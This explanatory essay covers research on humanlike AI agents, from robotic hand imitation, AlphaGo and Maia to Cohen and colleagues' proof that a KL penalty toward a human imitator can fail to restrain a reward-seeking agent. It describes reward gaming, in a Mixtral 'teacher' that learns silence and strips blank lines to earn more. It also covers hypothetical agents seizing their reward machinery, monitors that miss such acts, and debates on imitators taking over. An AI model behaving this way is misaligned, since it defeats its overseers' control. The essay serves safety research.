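In the next stage, reward training, the agent picks one of the 16 entries rather than setting the hand's joints directly. The decoder turns that entry into nine actions that suit the current situation. The agent can combine these sequences in any order that earns reward, but it has difficulty making a movement unlike any in the recordings.

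Nineteen people then compared pairs of clips. In one test, they chose the more humanlike of two clips, which could show agents or a person. In another, one clip always showed a person, and they had to identify it. The table leaves out three of the seven agents.

| Player | Preferred as more humanlike | Mistaken for the person | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 74% | – | 100% |
| Best agent limited to human fragments | 71% | 39% | 52% |
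| Cloned agent | 43% | 24% | 11% |
| Reward-trained agent that also learned from the recordings | 38% | 24% | 68% |
| Reward-trained agent without human data | 14% | 19% | 19% |

The 71% makes the best agent seem closer to human than it is, because it includes easy wins against much weaker agents. When judges compared this agent directly with a person, they chose it 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

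Skill affects some of these figures, since the cloned agent usually failed and judges complained about agents that couldn't even lift the hammer. But skill does not explain why the best agent beat the reward-trained agent that used the same recordings, because the reward-trained agent succeeded more often. Half of the reward-trained agent's training examples came from people, but nothing restricted it to human movements.

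In the door task, both agents opened the door in more than 90% of trials, but they did it differently. The agent limited to human fragments gripped the handle, turned it and pulled. The other pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. One judge wrote that its wrist "performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely". An onlooker who expected the hand to grip the handle would have predicted only the first agent's behavior correctly.

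The agent that moved more like a person was less successful at hammering in a nail. The unrestricted agent drove the nail in with one hard blow and always succeeded. The best fragment agent struck several times, as a person would, and succeeded in 56% of trials. The task allowed agents only 200 steps, while people took 451 on average. Allowing 450 steps raised the fragment agent's success rate to 72%. A developer who wants humanlike movement may therefore have to accept slower work.

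The method also depends heavily on whose movements it learns from. When the researchers trained it on only the worst quarter of the door recordings, success fell from 93% to 3%. With a random quarter, success was 48%.

The set of humanlike movements limits how the agent moves but not which goals it pursues. If it were rewarded for smashing a window instead of driving in a nail, it could use the same humanlike swing.

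### The 2026 follow-up

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* adds a second codebook. The encoder's output goes first to the closest of up to 64 finer entries and then to the closest of the original 16 main entries, which the decoder turns into movement. The finer entries are meant to help the main codebook cover variations within a movement, such as the broad approach, careful alignment and controlled touch in a reach. During reward training, the agent chooses a finer entry and the method looks up the matching main entry.

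The best version's average task success rose from 52% to 61%, still below the unrestricted agent's 68%. In a new ranking test with 22 judges, people won 71% of their comparisons, the best new agent won 54%, and the best of the older fragment agents won 48%. That older agent had scored 71% in 2025, and it probably did worse this time because the new ranking left out the weakest agents.

In direct comparisons with a person, judges mistook the best new agent for the human 43% of the time, against 37% for the best older one. If the researchers spread the trials evenly, each agent appeared in only about 53 of them, so the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. The human comparison was also imperfect. One judge mistook a real person for a machine because the remotely controlled hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice.

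The judges also saw only the agents' best attempts. For each agent and task, the researchers recorded 25 attempts, ranked them by a mixture of success and human-likeness, and drew the clips from the top five. Someone who worked with an agent regularly would see the weaker attempts as well.

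## Go and chess: what happened to humanlike play at superhuman strength

Go and chess programs learn from written records of moves, not from video, so they are only indirect evidence about agents trained on video. But they are the clearest cases of agents that surpassed every human player and that either started from human data or could be compared with it. The records also make it easy to measure how closely a program's play resembles a human's, because researchers can give the program a position from a real game and check whether its first choice is the move the person played.

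### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the developers of DeepMind's program AlphaGo first trained it to imitate people, using 30 million moves from human games. They then improved its policy network by reinforcement learning and trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from a given position.

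*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes how AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks in a search. The policy network picked out likely moves, the search explored what might follow, and the value network helped to judge the resulting positions. Such a search explores an unlikely move less at first, but good results can outweigh the move's low starting probability. Human habits therefore influence which moves the search explores first more than which move it finally chooses.

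In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google put the chance of a human playing its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, at 1 in 10,000. The behavioural cloning loss for a move that improbable is 9.2, compared with 0.7 for a move that people play half the time.

People sometimes play such improbable moves too. Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only one he won. Improbable moves are also fairly common as a group. About 325 points were empty when AlphaGo played move 37. If 200 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person would choose one of the 200 about 2% of the time. A person who made 100 such choices per game would play at least one of these moves in 87% of games. Most of them would be mistakes, so a spectator had good reason to take move 37 for a blunder. It was unusual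 because it was both improbable and strong.

The estimate also depends on when it was made. Google DeepMind (2017) reports that players of all levels tried new moves after the match, and quotes the world champion Shi Yue saying that AlphaGo's play had transformed Go and its players. A network trained on recent human games would presumably assign some of AlphaGo's moves a higher probability. Here people became more like the machine, which can make an agent easier to anticipate just as well as making the agent more like people.

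### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. It began with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, it ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network to predict both the moves chosen by the search and the winner of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

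Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on amateurs' games, then tested both kinds of network on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

On this scale, predicting an even chance for both players in every position would produce an error of 0.25. The paper's text says that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the published figures show the opposite.

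The self-taught AlphaGo Zero predicted human moves less accurately than the network trained on human games, but overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This led Silver and colleagues to suggest that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might be "qualitatively different to human play".

The difference in move prediction is small, however. A network trained without human games chose the professional's move about half the time, so much of the resemblance must come from the game itself, as it probably did when the Minecraft agent made planks before crafting tables. The human-trained network was at a disadvantage because it had learned from amateurs, and it predicted 60.4% of moves in amateur games outside its training data. Resemblance also did not fall steadily as strength rose. The larger self-taught network belonged to a stronger player than the smaller one did, yet it matched professionals slightly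 more often.

These percentages may make AlphaGo Zero seem more human than it was in a match. They describe the network's first choice before any search, and search raised the larger version's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. The test positions also came from professionals' games. In its own games, AlphaGo Zero could steer play into positions that no professional would have reached, where human experience is a poorer guide.

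An average also doesn't show where the differences are. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences for playing in the corners, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned only much later in training to read ladders, which are long capturing sequences that people study as beginners. Someone who saw a half-trained version play a sophisticated opening and assumed that it could read a ladder might have been wrong.

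### Maia

Chess programs had clearly surpassed the best human players by 2005, and chess sites have long weakened them so that people have a chance of winning, usually by limiting how many moves ahead the program looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this limit makes a program play more like a human. They took 15 versions of the leading engine, Stockfish, each with a different limit, and compared their moves with those of human players at nine skill levels.

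Limiting a chess engine's strength did not make it play like a weaker person. Stronger versions of Stockfish were better than weaker ones at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players. Leela, an open-source engine that learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, matched human moves more often than the limited versions of Stockfish. But *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020) found that Leela matched at most 46% of moves, and that its accuracy varied little with the players' skill. An engine can therefore lose as often as a person does while making different mistakes.

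The team's own program, Maia, has the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games and uses no search. The team's laboratory describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in a narrow band of ratings (CSSLab, 2020). Each version predicted moves most accurately for players near the rating it had learned from.

The newest version, Maia-3, is a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

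| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |

Allie, a model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also imitates how long people think and when they resign. GPT-3.5, a language model not designed for chess, did better than both older versions of Maia, likely in part because it received the earlier moves of the game and they did not. Monroe and colleagues found that showing Maia-3 the seven previous positions helped considerably, presumably because recent moves reveal a player's plan.

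A score of 57% is better than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player will not always make the same move in the same position. If people choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a perfect model of them can match at most 60% of their moves.

Maia stays humanlike partly because its developers do not try to make it stronger than people. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's aim as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes. Maia-3's rating scale runs to 5,000, but the strongest humans are rated about 3,000, so no human games show how a person rated 4,000 would play.

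Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". Their evidence is that the network design behind Maia-3 also made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. But Maia-3 learned from people and the new Leela network learned from games of self-play, so the result shows that one design can learn either humanlike or strong play, not that a single player can have both.

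*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) examines move prediction near the top of the human range. Its system takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns to adjust the probabilities. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, this reduced the prediction loss by less than 1%. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The best players evidently calculate things that a model of human habits misses, so predicting their moves requires some of the same calculation, and predicting a superhuman player's moves would require more.

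Carlson also found that bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules had supplied between 76% and 98% of the moves in his collections from players rated above 3000, before he removed them. A model trained on the unfiltered records to imitate the best human players would mostly have learned to play like an engine.

### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried to combine strength and resemblance in one player. Their method, piKL, chooses a policy π that maximises

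U(π) = expected reward of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where τ is a policy cloned from people and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike the penalty in the Minecraft experiment, which shaped the agent only during training, this one applies each time the agent decides what to do. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(reward(a)/λ)

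Suppose a position has two possible moves, one that people choose 9,999 times in 10,000 and one that they choose once. The reward is the probability of winning.

| λ | How often the agent plays the surprising move if it adds 5 points to a 40% chance of winning | If it adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | Practically always |
| 0.005 | 69% | Practically always |
| 0.001 | Practically always | Practically always |

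With λ at 0.01, the agent plays like a human when little is at stake but departs from human play when a strange move would nearly decide the game. This is efficient because it limits surprising moves to positions where they gain the most, but it also makes the agent least predictable when the stakes are highest.

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search, which has a similar penalty built in, and guided it with a network trained on human games. They varied how strongly the network influenced the search and measured how often the search chose the same move as the human player.

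| Players | Clone alone | Best setting | Weakest human influence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search made the clone play more like a human, probably because people also look ahead, but too much made it less humanlike. The clone with search also won more than 85% of its games against the clone without it, a lead of about 300 rating points. Strength and resemblance to human play therefore increased together up to a point. But the clone of 1900-rated players was hundreds of points weaker than the people it imitated, so much of the gain in strength may only have closed that gap. The team did not test the programs against people, and these results do not show humanlike play at superhuman strength.

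Diplomacy is a better test than Go or chess of living alongside others, because its seven players have to cooperate as well as compete. Jacob and colleagues used the version of the game without messages. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people. In games among a mixed group of agents, piKL with λ at 0.001 took 32.9% of the points, compared with 7.9% for the clone.

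Agents trained mainly by reward were much worse at predicting human orders in Diplomacy. One that learned from scratch matched 29.1% of them, and one that started from human data matched 37.8%. Jacob and colleagues also cite earlier work in which cooperation broke down when reward training started from a clone of human play. This is some of the most direct evidence that starting from human behaviour is not enough to preserve it. The cooperation that the agents lost was useful as well as human, because Diplomacy players need each other's help.

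### Forecasting the moves and forecasting the result

Rating systems turn a difference in strength into a forecast. If one player's rating is d points higher, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The stronger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating 327 points above that of AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. That gap implies an 87% chance of winning each game, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100. Someone who had never played Go could have made that forecast from the ratings, but nobody could have listed the moves in advance, because anyone who could forecast a superhuman player's every move could play just as well by making the same moves.

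When two people of equal skill play chess, each is equally likely to win, but Maia-3 can predict more than half of their moves. Training an agent to be stronger can make its results more predictable while making its moves less predictable.

A forecast of a game's result also covers only what the reward measures. AlphaGo Zero's reward was the same for a narrow win as for a large one, so knowing that it would win did not help predict the margin. In the 20 published games from its 100–0 match against an older program, the older program resigned 16 times and lost the other four by a point and a half or less.

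In Go this ignorance is harmless, because no legal move hurts anyone and players care mainly about who wins. When an agent shares a space or a task with people, forecasts of its moves matter most. A pedestrian needs to know what a car will do in the next second, even if its passenger may be content to know that it will arrive. Milani and colleagues note that other drivers must be able to anticipate automated vehicles. They also cite evidence that agents which had beaten world champions at video games behaved so unusually that mixed teams of people and AI did far worse.

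When an agent works alone for long periods, predicting the result probably matters more than predicting each step, since nobody is watching each step. But predicting the result requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. That is clear for DeepMind's Go programs, because the rules define winning and DeepMind trained the programs to win. If an agent had a goal its developers did not intend, greater skill would make it more likely to reach that goal, and the only safe prediction would be a result they did not want.

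A monitor that only checks whether a person would take each action can block good actions and allow bad ones. In Go, blocking every move that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance or less of playing would have stopped both move 37 and Lee's winning move 78, while letting common human blunders through. To tell good moves from bad ones, the monitor would have to predict their consequences. In DeepMind's test, the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win but worse at predicting what professionals would play, so the best judge of an agent's moves may itself be less humanlike. People can check such a judge against thousands of finished Go games, but they may have few finished cases for an agent acting in the world, where some mistakes could be irreversible.

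## A proof that staying close to a human imitator can fail

A KL penalty helped the Minecraft agent keep skills it had learned from video, and a similar penalty kept a Diplomacy player close to human play. Neither experiment tested whether such a penalty restrains an agent that could get more reward by behaving badly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that, under certain assumptions, the penalty may fail to restrain such an agent.

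In Cohen and colleagues' setting, people whom the developers trust take the first actions, and a model learns to predict them. An agent then takes over and tries to maximise reward, but the developers limit its total divergence from the predictive model over its lifetime. The reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent earning nearly all of it is probably doing something bad. For example, the agent might take control of the machinery that computes its reward and keep people away from it. Developers might expect the limit to prevent this, because no trusted person would do it.

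### What one action costs

The less likely the imitator is to take an action, the more the agent adds to its divergence from the imitator by taking it. If the agent is certain to take an action that the imitator rates at 1 in 10,000, it adds ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). A ten-minute Minecraft game has 12,000 actions, so if the agent matches the imitator's probabilities exactly for all the others, its average divergence is less than 0.001 nats per action.

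An agent would have about the same average divergence if it faced a fence at every one of those 12,000 actions and broke through it 11.2% of the time, while people do so 10% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average couldn't tell this slight change of habit from a single decisive act, such as setting off explosives in a neighbour's house. Someone watching the game would have seen thousands of human-looking actions before the explosion and had little reason to expect it.

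### Why the imitator can't rule the act out

The proof shows why a careful imitator can't give the explosion a probability of zero in a situation it has never seen. If it did, the penalty for the explosion would be infinite and the agent could never choose it.

A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about a person and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. Suppose one hypothesis is that a player always leaves other people's houses alone, and another is that the player does so until the first thunderstorm and then burns them down. If the recordings contain no thunderstorm, both hypotheses have made identical predictions, and the imitator can prefer the first only because it is simpler. When a storm comes, the imitator still gives arson some probability.

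The agent can exploit this by copying the imitator until the storm, which keeps its divergence from the imitator at zero, and then burning a house. Burning more houses adds little divergence, because the first fire is strong evidence for the second hypothesis and the imitator now predicts more fires. If ordinary actions can cause some other novel event, the agent doesn't have to wait for a storm.

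### The bound

Cohen and colleagues use an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could predict the person. Each starts with a weight of 2^−length, where length is the program's size in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises an event E, and K of a function or number is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

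For every program in the imitator's collection, the proof constructs a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens for the first time, then predicts that the person will follow a policy π whose expected reward exceeds some target v. The target can be as close as one likes to the best achievable. The twin is longer than the original by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d

where U is the reward function, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through policies. The third term is there because the search has to know when it has found a good enough policy. Choosing v so that the product is a simple number can keep this term small.

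Before E, each twin has predicted exactly as well as its original, so it still has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Together, the twins hold at least that share of the total. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it, which means

D(π ‖ ξ) < Δ bits

over the rest of the agent's life. One bit is 0.69 nats.

Cohen and colleagues call d small but give no figure for Δ. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, so a lifetime limit of 20 nats might well exclude the policy. But an agent that acts 20 times a second takes about 631 million actions a year, so over a year the bound averages about a millionth of a nat per action. A limit on the average per action would have to be lower than that to exclude the policy.

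More recordings help very little. As they cover more events, the simplest novel event still to come takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the agent's billionth step happens only once and is easy to describe.

Better imitation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.0001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does.

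The proof relies on Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and a neural network may not assign the same probability to simple but unfamiliar behaviour. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. The conclusion that such a policy would be harmful depends on a separate assumption about the reward.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

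Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student. Another program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the imitator that limited the agent. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

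The team first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for divergence at each token, but could not tune it. Either the agent found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. So they built the agent with a limit on its total divergence over the whole conversation, and raised that limit during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student replied with silence, which the scoring program rated as neutral, so each empty exchange earned 0.5. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

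The agents used much of their budgets on the first few empty replies. Once the transcript contained several, Mixtral predicted more of them, so further empty replies added very little divergence. When the team doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budgets, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. The average divergence per token had halved, yet neither agent behaved more like the original model. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence rather than the per-token average.

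They also asked GPT-3.5 to compare transcripts. It usually preferred those from the model that reward training had changed less.

| Comparison | Less-changed model judged better | Less-changed model judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

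The last column shows that reward training can make an agent simpler and more predictable while making it worse at its job.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do what the imitator would do in only one conversation out of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data shows a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. But they did not measure how often such silence occurs in the data, which may include blank templates and broken transcripts. The experiment also does not show that high-reward strategies are generally simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, since silence would have been simple whatever the reward.

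### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator rather than the way developers measure divergence. Their replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator uses only the hypotheses with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

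Suppose three hypotheses about a player at a fence are still plausible.

| | Walk round the fence | Break through it | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 95% | 5% | – |
| Second hypothesis | 90% | 10% | – |
| Third hypothesis | 60% | 40% | – |
| The imitator | 60% | 5% | 35% |

If one of these hypotheses describes the player correctly, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the player does. An action the player would never take gets a probability of zero, and an agent with a finite KL budget can't take it. More generally, if ν is this imitator and μ is the person, then ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a, and so

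D(π ‖ ν) ≥ D(π ‖ μ)

for any policy π. Staying within a budget measured from the imitator therefore guarantees staying within the same budget measured from the person. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The guarantee depends on a threshold, α, that the developers choose. The imitator keeps a hypothesis if the hypothesis's weight is at least α times the combined weight of it and all more likely hypotheses. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that chance is at most 0.1%. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator ask more often.

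Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chose. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any run.

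The proven limit on asking is far too loose to be useful in practice. It caps the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If every hypothesis in the restaurant example starts with equal weight, the limit is about 10⁵⁰.

Nobody yet knows how to run this imitator, even approximately, with a model as complex as Mixtral. The true description of the person must be among the hypotheses, and developers have to choose α without knowing how much weight that description starts with. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. Someone also has to be available to answer, and that is hard to arrange when an agent acts 20 times a second.

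Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a Bayesian agent's uncertainty about new situations as a safeguard. Their agent maximises reward instead of staying close to an imitator. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a huge loss, −L, as possible too. After an unprecedented event, the agent can't rule out that this loss will follow. A trusted mentor takes over if the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of suffering the loss from then on is enough for the mentor to take over.

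Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. This design is not computable either, and they have not tested it. It also blocks beneficial new behavior, and the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

### Objections to asking for help

Michael Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post about the imitator that asks for help, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), drew a long discussion. The researcher Paul Christiano worried that the imitator might have to ask far too often. Some treacherous hypotheses may predict the person perfectly until a certain moment and then predict something catastrophic, like the twins in the later proof. If the moment differs for each hypothesis, the imitator has to ask at each of those moments. Christiano thought the true description of a person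 could easily be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. There could then be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous hypotheses simpler than the true one, and ruling them out one at a time would take about 10³⁰ questions.

Cohen replied that the true description should be the shorter one, because a treacherous hypothesis has to predict what the person would do and also specify when to deviate. He added that many such hypotheses might deviate at the same important moment, in which case one question would expose them all. Christiano was not convinced, because a short program can generate and run a longer one, so the part that predicts the person may take more bits to describe than the whole hypothesis. A hypothesis may also simulate an agent that can plan, and that agent would avoid deviating when the imitator was likely to ask.

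The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that would need fewer questions. Christiano agreed that it solved the problem for people who always act the same way in the same situation, but the number of questions still depended on how much more weight treacherous hypotheses had than the true one. He added that running many hypotheses at once could take a lot of computation.

Evan Hubinger raised the more practical problem that ordinary training produces a single network rather than a ranked set of hypotheses. Networks trained in the same way also tend to behave alike, so they may agree even when they are all wrong, and the imitator would then not ask the human for help. Kosoy suggested using different random starting points or adding noise to the training, but it is unclear whether this would produce enough variety.

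Staying close to people also limits what an agent can achieve. AlphaGo's move 37 would incur the same penalty of 9.2 nats as the explosion in the neighbour's house. People can recognise a won game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps to it, so a reward may remain a useful guide where human behaviour does not. But people who understand a new situation well enough to reward the right result can often also tell what normal behaviour there would look like. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman ability and aim only for "decently-superhuman performance".

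### What carries over to agents trained on video

The proof concerns agents that seek reward. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation without reward training. But developers recreate the proof's basic setup if they clone a policy from video and then train it by reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone. The clone will probably assign some probability to actions that nobody took in the footage, and reward training can make those actions common.

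A penalty for diverging from the reference clone may be easier to exploit if the clone has a long memory. In the earlier griefing example, 1% of players grief at every one of a game's 100 chances and the rest never do. Suppose reward training produces an agent that always griefs. If the clone's predictions use the whole game so far, the first act adds 4.6 nats to the penalty and the other 99 add nothing, because only a griefer would have committed the first. If its predictions use only the current frame, and the frame shows no sign of earlier damage, every act adds 4.6 nats and the total is 461.

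The proof puts the agent's policy first in the divergence, as developers of language models usually do. The Minecraft team put the pretrained policy first, so the theorem does not apply directly to their penalty. That penalty can be even weaker for actions people almost never take, as in the earlier tunnelling example.

No one seems to have published a test of the proof's predictions on an agent trained on video. Researchers could run one in Minecraft by giving a cloned agent a flawed reward, such as a point for every sheep in its pen, even those that belong to others, and a fixed limit on its total divergence from the imitator in each game. They could then record when the agent diverges. If most of the divergence occurs during a few thefts, the average divergence would be a poor measure of how safely the agent behaves.

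Researchers could also put people in the same situations and count how often they steal. If people steal about as often as the clone predicts, the agent is amplifying a real human habit. If people steal much less often, the agent is exploiting the clone's uncertainty about people, which is the failure the proof describes.

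## Whether acting like a human means having human goals

Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for agents that seek reward. Developers could avoid the problem by training a model only to imitate people. Researchers disagree about whether such a model would be safe, partly because they disagree about whether a model that acts like a person would also have a person's goals.

*Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* proposes building such a model from video. A thousand volunteers would each record about 14 hours a day for five years, producing about 25.6 million hours of footage, 365 times as much as the VPT agent learned from. The essay estimates that collecting it would cost about $1.4 million, more than half of that for storage.

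According to the essay, pretraining on human video should bring many of the safety benefits of whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for copying a person's brain into a computer. Developers could choose whom to imitate, such as people who want to make AI safe, and have the copies work on the safety of more powerful systems. But footage would constrain the model less than a brain scan would.

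The essay favours video over text partly because of a point it quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The web contains sentences that perhaps no human could have predicted, such as the results of experiments, so a model trained to predict them has a harder task than being human and may not learn to think like a human. First-person video has the same drawback if the model must predict the whole picture, including traffic, weather and other people. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, another proposal to imitate people, describes this as its biggest obstacle. It calls for giving the model enough information about the surroundings that the model has to predict only the person. Behavioural cloning comes closer to this because it predicts only actions.

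### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A model that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes it to imitate people well.

The fact that nobody has taken over the world is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reason may be only that nobody could. Recordings can't show what people would do with abilities they never had. If an imitator is safe because it is no more capable than a person, its safety doesn't depend on its goals, and it could become less safe if developers ran it much faster or made a million copies. The claim that few people would accept extinction doesn't have this weakness and is almost certainly true, but a model would have to learn it from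 how people act in much more ordinary situations.

The argument is also only about extinction. A clone that griefs other players in 1% of Minecraft games or rolls through stop signs could imitate people very well and pose no threat to humanity.

### Copying a planner

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that imitators are dangerous. In one, from the post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger warns that an imitator's copy of human planning may differ from the original in an important way. For example, a person may plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, while the model learns a version without those limits.

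Suppose Minecraft players gather wood until they have enough for a house, but every recording ends before they reach that point. The footage is then consistent with either a player who will stop or one who will cut down every tree on the map. Longer recordings would help distinguish the two, which is an advantage of filming people for five years.

Cohen and Hutter describe Krueger's worry that "do this optimally" is simpler to learn than "do this as a human would". They reply that even people's most careful work looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to ensure success, so the recordings would be evidence against the hypothesis that people plan optimally. A model that treated people as optimal in a few special situations and as ordinary humans everywhere else would be a cumbersome explanation of the data.

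This is a good reply to the idea of an unlimited planner, which would have behaved differently in many recorded situations. It works less well against a planner whose goal is only slightly wrong, because the recordings may contain no situation where the difference shows. Krueger was unsure how much this problem matters and noted that such mistakes might be fairly harmless. He also suggested that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the limits on human planning, which would create a dangerous period. A model that learns from stored video does not act in the world during that period, so the danger would arise mainly if developers stopped training too early.

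Cohen and Hutter answer three other arguments. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that the part making those choices might try to take over the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing would carry out the plans it simulates. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that treats its own past actions as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it, but Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors don't know how to take over the real world either.

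### Christiano's two doubts

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen discussed treacherous hypotheses, which predict a person's behaviour correctly until they predict a catastrophe. Christiano had suggested in 2016 that such hypotheses might arise if a predictor considers the possibility that intelligent beings in another universe are producing its data. These beings would reproduce human behaviour accurately, then make a deliberate "mistake" when doing so would give them influence over our world.

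Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation is needlessly complicated. To reproduce the data, the beings would have to identify our world and the place in it where the recordings were made, which takes as much information as an ordinary explanation needs. Removing the beings therefore leaves a simpler hypothesis that predicts the data equally well. Christiano claims only that his argument might be correct, and the two sides have not resolved their disagreement.

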